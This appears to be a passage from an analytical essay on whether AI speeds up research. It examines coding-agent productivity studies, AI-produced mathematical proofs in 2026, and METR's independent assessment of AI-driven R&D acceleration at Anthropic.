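Most early experiments found larger gains for novices. In a trial by Peng and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, wrote a simple web server 56% faster, and the less experienced gained more. Field experiments by Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers in those field experiments who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which fits METR's first trial. However, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out, these studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs themselves, may help different people.

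The best data on agents come from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed the company's engineers from January to April 2026 and counted their merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. Engineers who started using agents in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests than a statistical model predicted from the output of colleagues who never used agents. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools.

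Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with and without agents. The increases were largest for people who were new to the company and people who had been there longest. Engineers with 5 to 15 years' service had a smaller increase of about 21%. The result for newcomers is doubtful, because recent hires tend to produce more each month anyway. The large increase among veterans does not fit the idea that AI mainly helps beginners. One engineer suggested that senior people are good at dividing work into pieces for an agent and checking the results. But people may also use agents most in weeks when their work is easy. All three researchers work for a company that sells such tools.

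Surveys disagree about whether experienced programmers benefit more or less from AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research, many of them graduate students. Among those who used AI, the less experienced rated it as more helpful. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.14, so experience accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Scientists who seldom tested their code or had colleagues review it also reported larger gains. Among those who often used these practices, experience made little difference.

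The strongest predictor of perceived productivity was how many lines of AI-written code a scientist usually accepted at once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by whether it works. Novices may well gain more from AI, but they may also miss more of its mistakes. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure the speed or quality of anyone's work.

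A survey of professional developers by the research company SlashData in early 2026 found the opposite pattern. ITmedia's Japanese-language article *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」* reports that 62% of developers with at least 16 years' experience said AI tools had reduced the time they spent on repetitive work, compared with 42% of those with two years or less. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on either one alone to judge who benefits.

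### From felt gains to research speedup

Self-reported gains have grown since the first trial. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics (METR 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff reported a median gain of four times in March 2026.

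METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value. Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was running. They were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but the trial's developers were equally sure of their own gains. For mathematicians and AI laboratories too, a self-reported gain is weak evidence unless somebody has measured the output.

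An accurate estimate of time saved can still mislead, because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, at an hour each, and half writing code changes, at five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour and does nothing for documents. The engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day, and now produces 4 of each. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), the gain depends on the question:

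| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √16 ÷ √3.2 | 2.24 times |
| How long would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

An engineer who reports a threefold speedup has answered the last question correctly, but the work is only 2.24 times as valuable. This gap between speedup and value grows when people take on tasks just because AI has made them quick, such as making an elaborate chart that nobody needed.

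Some of the gain in individual output is also lost before a product is finished. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more code and submitted 23% more pull requests, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The rate at which they completed planned tasks and major features did not change significantly, nor did the size of those tasks. Code review had become the bottleneck. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time for a change to pass review rose from 7 days to 10.5. The rise in pull requests is close to Microsoft's 24%, so that figure may also overstate how much more software Microsoft's engineers finished.

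Research is also limited by computation. Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much extra code increases a researcher's output. If coding took up a share β of the researcher's time before AI, and AI multiplies the amount of code by M while leaving other work unchanged, total output rises by a factor of M^β. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 to allow for that much padding reduces the gain in output to about 2.1 times.

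Kwa estimates the speed of the whole research programme from the researcher's output using Ryan Greenblatt's rule that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If computation stays the same, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and multiplying it by 2.1 makes research 1.5 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives with choosing or interpreting experiments, so the true figure could be higher. But if the rule is even roughly right, a laboratory whose researchers write eight times as much code may be doing research less than twice as fast.

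## Mathematics in 2026

The programming studies are weak evidence about discovery, and mathematics is a clearer test. An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so a correct solution moves the frontier. Mathematicians also rarely have to wait for experiments.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. Each complex number has two coordinates, called its real and imaginary parts. The function's zeros are the inputs for which it equals zero, and their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the real part is always exactly 1/2. It follows that the number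 of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of proved theorems, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, as Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026). Others soon cut the code to 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

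Alpöge described the division of labour in a note that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two different methods that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov about a related problem. That argument uses the number of times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude were trying to imitate this repetition with chains of objects called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chains should be. The note's timeline covers less than six weeks and begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, so the discovery also depended on a rival's published work.

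Few people could have done what Alpöge did. He graduated at the top of his class at Harvard, earned a doctorate at Princeton, and had said after graduating that his dream was to solve this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

An attempt in August gives some idea of what Claude could do without Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic asked an internal version to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it doesn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. Comparing the August and November results can't isolate Alpöge's contribution, because the model may have improved in between.

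Expert forecasts put the proof many years too late. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 a month earlier. In METR's first programming trial, by contrast, the experts had expected too much of AI.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI's October results needed much less human guidance than Alpöge provided. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had tried. The prompts told the model to aim for a full solution even if the problem was open, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People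 still chose the problems and wrote the prompts.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had proved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). We therefore can't tell whether the failures share a feature, such as needing a new theory.

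The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If the average leaves out failures, and each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per problem with progress is about eleven times higher, still much less than a mathematician's annual salary. By comparison, OpenAI had run about 10,000 agents for 88 hours in September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

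One of the few October results that took more than one prompt was a 199-page proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The proof limits the error in the estimated number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), or about 10^14 when x is 10^16. The Riemann hypothesis would lower this bound to about 10^8.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of how much faster the frontier moved. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the previous single-year record of four and at least 68 times the 1992 to 2025 average.

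djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the objection that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which arguably requires more searching than understanding.

The count leaves out the work of producing new questions and techniques, which AI may have sped up much less, so neither 16 nor 68 is a research speedup for mathematics as a whole. At 64 a year, the remaining 68 problems on the list would last about 13 months. Defector argues that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians have replenished them by inventing new ones while struggling with the old. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, warned that AI laboratories risked closing lines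 of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions.

### What experts did with a finished proof

In early October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper about two basic problems in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard methods take about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

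An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false. The two authors, both experts in the field, then simplified and strengthened it. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first change reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, if the method is otherwise unchanged. The practical gain is negligible, but the result disproves a limit that researchers had believed in for decades.

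The model made the discovery here, and the experts improved and simplified it. The simplification was partly diffusion from a model to people, because it made the result easier for others to use. Human researchers can then build on such results, as they did in May after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that people adapted the proof technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture.

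Some AI results are harder to learn from than others. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two that Alpöge announced last summer. Mathematicians soon understood the first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. A month later, Alpöge announced huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with a special pattern, but with no indication of how the model had achieved it. Williamson's examples appear in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a Guardian article.

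### Who gained?

Leading experts reported that AI sped up some of their work. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder that a day with GPT-5.5 Pro had covered routine work that would once have taken weeks. In July, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, a fair number of whom had found AI helpful in limited ways. The programming trials showed such self-reports to be unreliable, and these ones also predate the models that produced most of the autumn's results.

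AI models also solved problems that experts had hoped to solve themselves. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, twice saw a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Heriot-Watt University had dreamed of seeing ten problems solved during his career, and OpenAI has probably solved eight of them, according to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026). He gained a great deal if his aim was to know the answers, but lost out if he wanted to find them himself.

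People working outside their speciality may have gained the most relative to what they could do before. GeekWeek reports that Fournier-Facio named two problems in group theory, the study of symmetry, that seemed ready for AI. A few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, a sixteen-year-old using GPT-6.2 Astra had built a catalogue of 168 proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* that Lean had verified the stated results of 87 of them.

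Proof checking helps explain why amateurs could contribute. An amateur with a Lean proof can leave most of the checking to the computer, whereas the Kenyan business owners had to judge the AI's advice themselves, and the weaker ones often chose badly.

The main remaining question is whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some agents produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems.

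Access to unreleased models mattered most for the famous problems. Internal models produced OpenAI's October results and the 3SUM proof, and djbinder notes that Alpöge used internal versions of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. An equally skilled mathematician outside the companies could not have done the same work at the time. This advantage shrinks when companies release their models, and OpenAI says it is working to release the one behind its October results. But as long as the companies have stronger models they haven't released, their own staff can try the most valuable problems first.

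For many of the October results, it is hard to name anyone who became a better mathematician, because nobody had to understand the proofs to produce them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Much of the benefit will come only when mathematicians or AI do that work.

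These cases contradict the diffusion claim, because AI did far more than help followers catch up with the best mathematicians. They don't show whether AI increased leading experts' output more than outsiders'.

### How early-career mathematicians responded

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three MIT researchers, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, so the survey may understate the effect of the autumn's results.

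According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, a Hindi-language report on the survey, about 76% of respondents expected AI to make permanent university posts harder to get, and a similar share felt less motivated to work on hard problems. About 55% disliked using AI in their research, although many used it to search for papers or check for mistakes.

The survey measures expectations and feelings, so it doesn't show whether these mathematicians became more productive. It does suggest that AI could slow diffusion, because some respondents had become reluctant to share unfinished work for fear that somebody would use AI to finish it first. Doctoral students in India have similar worries, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. If many people withhold early ideas, mathematicians will learn less from one another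 even as they learn more from AI.

### How a model can make its own training data

Automatic checking lets a model add to the limited number of proofs that people have written. If a model could only imitate those proofs, they would limit the data it could learn from.

The process starts with a problem stated exactly in Lean. The model writes many attempts at a proof, and Lean rejects any that contain an invalid step. The developer then trains the model on the attempts that pass, or uses reinforcement learning to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The improved model solves some problems it could not solve before, and those proofs become training examples for the next round.

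A model can benefit from this even if it is nearly always wrong. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success on a given problem is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. About 990,000 of the million attempts are wrong, so training on all of them would mostly teach the model mistakes. Lean rejects the wrong ones and leaves about 10,000 correct proofs, which cover about 6,300 problems.

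| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Problems solved out of 10,000, with 100 attempts at each |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 100 |
| 0.1% | About 950 |
| 1% | About 6,300 |
| 10% | Nearly all |

As the first row shows, human proofs still matter because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its successes, and it usually gets that far by studying people's work. Once it exhausts the easier problems, it also needs harder ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and learned from those. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

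With enough such problems, computation becomes the limit instead of data, because the model must write many attempts in each round. Writing the statements can also slow progress. Left to Solve listed 57,410 open problems but had exact Lean statements for only 1,939. A model can translate the rest, but mistranslations could lead to more proofs of the wrong statements.

When OpenAI released the October results, it did not describe how it had trained the model, so we don't know how much this process contributed to them. General pretraining probably mattered too, since OpenAI's models began to solve open problems only once their pretraining loss had fallen far enough. The model's skill also seems to extend beyond formal proofs. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October problems, so most of the solutions were in ordinary mathematical prose. Four days after the release,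 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14.

Models could still depend on human data in another way, if they only combine existing ideas. GeekWeek reported that many of the October papers joined concepts from distant branches of mathematics. Even the paper on the zeros of the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Gans similarly describes AI as a tool for recombining existing knowledge. But recombination can produce discoveries, since nobody knew these theorems before.

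Some results also look less like recombination. In November, Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim about the limits of efficient calculation. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence*, that no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose.

### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

Being able to check results easily does not guarantee new methods. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians are especially interested in its rational points, whose coordinates are both whole numbers or fractions. A straight line through two of these points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the infinite families. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

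Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used an internal version of Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30, which entered the database of records on 20 August 2026. Three days later they added one of rank at least 31, according to Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026). By November, AI-assisted searches had reached 32.

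The prompt for the first of these curves, which Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces, defined the rank and required the numbers in the equation and 30 independent points. A computer can easily check that each point lies on the curve and that the points are independent. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that these searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. AI made the search much faster but did not find a fundamentally better method.

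One plausible reason is that a check rejects bad curves but gives little guidance on where to look for good ones. The search also can't settle the main question, which is whether rank has a limit. A curve of rank 32 shows that any limit must be at least 32, but a limit could still exist no matter how many records people break. Settling the question requires a theoretical argument, and nobody has found one.

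### Fields without cheap checking

Even in mathematics, AI has done best at the part a computer can check. Lean tests whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is clear or worth having. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Guardian that the AI proofs she had examined were inelegant and buried their ideas. She pointed out that developers train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. Developers could also reward clarity, but they would need people to judge it, or a model that imitates people's judgement and may reward the wrong things.

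Outside mathematics, even checking that a result is correct can take a lot of work. Defector suggests that fields become harder for AI as they rely less on deduction and more on observation. It places theoretical computer science next to mathematics, with physics further away. It reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (fragments of text) trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. One failed attempt is weak evidence about what AI can do in physics. The general argument is stronger, because a consistent theory of gravity may still not describe the universe, and physicists can find that out only by measurement.

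Fields that depend on measurement would therefore struggle to copy the training process that works for proofs. If each test took three weeks and a laboratory could run 100 at a time, testing a million of a model's ideas, the number of attempts in the example above, would take about 577 years. Simulations could replace some tests, but only where scientists already understand the system well enough to simulate it accurately.

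## Anthropic: a frontier lab measured from inside

Most of the work behind a new AI model stays inside the company that makes it, but in 2026 METR, the nonprofit that ran the programming trials, got an unusually close look at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic makes some of the strongest models in the world, so if METR is right, AI has sped up frontier research.

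### The investigation

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, and records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. They also saw staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, so it depended heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

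NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and tokens to run them. Anthropic's power to redact any non-public information was a more serious restriction. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on hidden evidence.

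Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

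METR says that much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. One reason to give METR's judgement some weight is that the evidence changed its staff's minds. According to thezvi, they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's own interests could bias its figures in either direction. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors like rapid progress. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the earlier pace, which gives it a reason to report less. METR found that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's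 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A single score for many tests

The main public evidence for the doubling is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Developers use such indexes because a single benchmark can't track progress for long. Once models get nearly everything right, a better model can't score much higher, and older models may not have been tested on newer, harder benchmarks.

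Both indexes rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's index, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can get places on the same scale without having taken any of the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method, notes that it therefore copes well with missing scores.

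Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* = 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one with 160 would score 73%, and one with 170 would score 88%. The second step adds fewer percentage points than the first, but both multiply the odds of success (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by about 2.7. If the odds on a benchmark used to triple every year, progress that is "twice as fast" would raise them ninefold a year, though that wouldn't make the model two or three times as useful.

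According to *Epoch AI*, a page from the same unofficial summary, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without the private data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index. If so, a company that concentrated on those skills would seem to improve faster on the AECI than on a broader index.

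### From index scores to a doubling

METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

Much of the recent evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

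The unreleased models also make it less plausible that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though they cover only a few months. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue for that view. The difference matters because a single jump would soon stop affecting forecasts, while a faster rate would keep adding to progress.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Those laboratories may have sped up less than Anthropic, or Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before.

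METR says a low starting rate may have led it to overestimate the acceleration, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the report's summary in German. Other companies' progress makes this a real concern. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. It links the change to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. Some of Anthropic's later acceleration could be a delayed benefit from methods its rivals had used first, which would make that part diffusion even though it took place at a leading laboratory.

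METR's overall judgement of a doubling took into account both the hidden evidence and the index. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. thezvi summarises this as a confidence interval, but METR presents it as a subjective range. According to uncutnews' translation, most of the METR staff on the project had come to believe in a doubling, but disagreements remained.

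The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with answers that can be marked, and developers can use similar problems for reinforcement learning. AI may have improved more slowly at work that is hard to mark, such as deciding which research question is worth a year of effort. Epoch AI doubts that the acceleration it found extends to tasks that are harder to verify. But METR saw some evidence that the AECI had at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact. The index could therefore be wrong in either direction, and nobody has a comparable measure for the work it leaves out.

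### Larger training runs do not explain it

METR saw figures for training computation in many parts of Anthropic's work and says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That would rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic started to train much larger models.

Training runs may have kept growing. If they grew at the old rate, they would have contributed as much to progress as before, so everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose growth in training computation used to provide half of all progress. Taking the old rate of progress as 1, computation would still contribute 0.5, leaving 1.4 of the new total of 1.9 for better methods and data. These used to contribute 0.5, so their contribution would now be 2.8 times as large. If computation had provided only a fifth of earlier progress, their contribution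 would be about 2.1 times as large.

METR's finding covers only the computation used to train models, so it does not rule out faster growth in the computation used for experiments. Such growth could also have sped up research, which leaves a gap in the argument for AI's role.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's employees said AI mainly helped them with their research and rarely made important contributions without them, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

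The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1, and without it the pace would have been 1.2. On these figures, AI made progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the same calculation would give about 1.2 times, and if it were 3, about 2.1 times. These figures count only the help AI has added since the earlier period, when Anthropic's researchers were already using it.

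Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed objection to the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computation for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half once this extra computation is counted separately.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule for research speed, labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its computation for experiments, research goes twice as fast. Labour alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so labour accounts for 55% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. If that proportion applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's share drops to 44%.

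Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, while METR had seen much more of what it did. Part of the disagreement is also about how to assign credit, because the extra chips would have been less useful if AI had not given researchers more to test. The distinction still matters for anyone trying to catch up, because a laboratory with the same AI help but no extra chips would get the 1.46, not the 2.

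Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had made similarly strong criticisms of an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the number of people asked, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such gains.

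Even if employees' answers were accurate, they would imply a much smaller gain for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold gain for staff would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's rule implies that twelve times as much labour, with computation for experiments unchanged, would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the range METR considers likely. Labour would need to be about 3.5 times as effective for research to go twice as fast. So either employees overestimated their gains several-fold, or much of the gain went into work that did little to improve the models.

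Most forecasters, by contrast, guessed too low. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The index is better evidence than the forecasts or the polls because it measures the models that the research produced.

### Limits over the next 12 months

METR also considered whether a lack of better methods, data, or computation for training or experiments might soon stop Anthropic from improving its models. It found no evidence that any of these shortages would be a significant obstacle in the next 12 months, and concluded that progress could well accelerate further.

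METR was much less sure of this than of the doubling. Its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which limit came closest to mattering or what changed METR's mind.

The doubling may be better evidence about data than this forecast is. If data had already been the limit in 2025, faster research alone could not have doubled Anthropic's pace. Either the company still had data to spare, or the supply grew along with the research. The second is quite possible, since research can produce more data or make better use of what exists. METR's records included improvements in data efficiency, but their size isn't public.

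This is evidence against a fixed data limit on well-specified tasks up to October 2026. It is weaker evidence about tasks without automatic scoring, where developers can't produce new training data as easily. A 12-month forecast also doesn't rule out a data shortage that would take two or three years to appear.

### What the doubling leaves open about followers

Anthropic's case is strong evidence against the pure form of the diffusion claim, which holds that AI helps followers but doesn't speed up the frontier. Even if AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration rather than 80%, a doubling in the overall speed of progress at Anthropic would mean that AI alone sped it up by a factor of about 1.3. The evidence would be weak only if the true acceleration were near the bottom of the range and most of it came from Anthropic adopting its rivals' methods.

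METR measured one leading company and no followers, so followers could still have gained more. In the model of the gap, frontier speed doubles in three rows, and the follower ends up 3, 6 or 8 months behind depending on how AI affects the follower's own discoveries and diffusion. METR's result fits all three rows.

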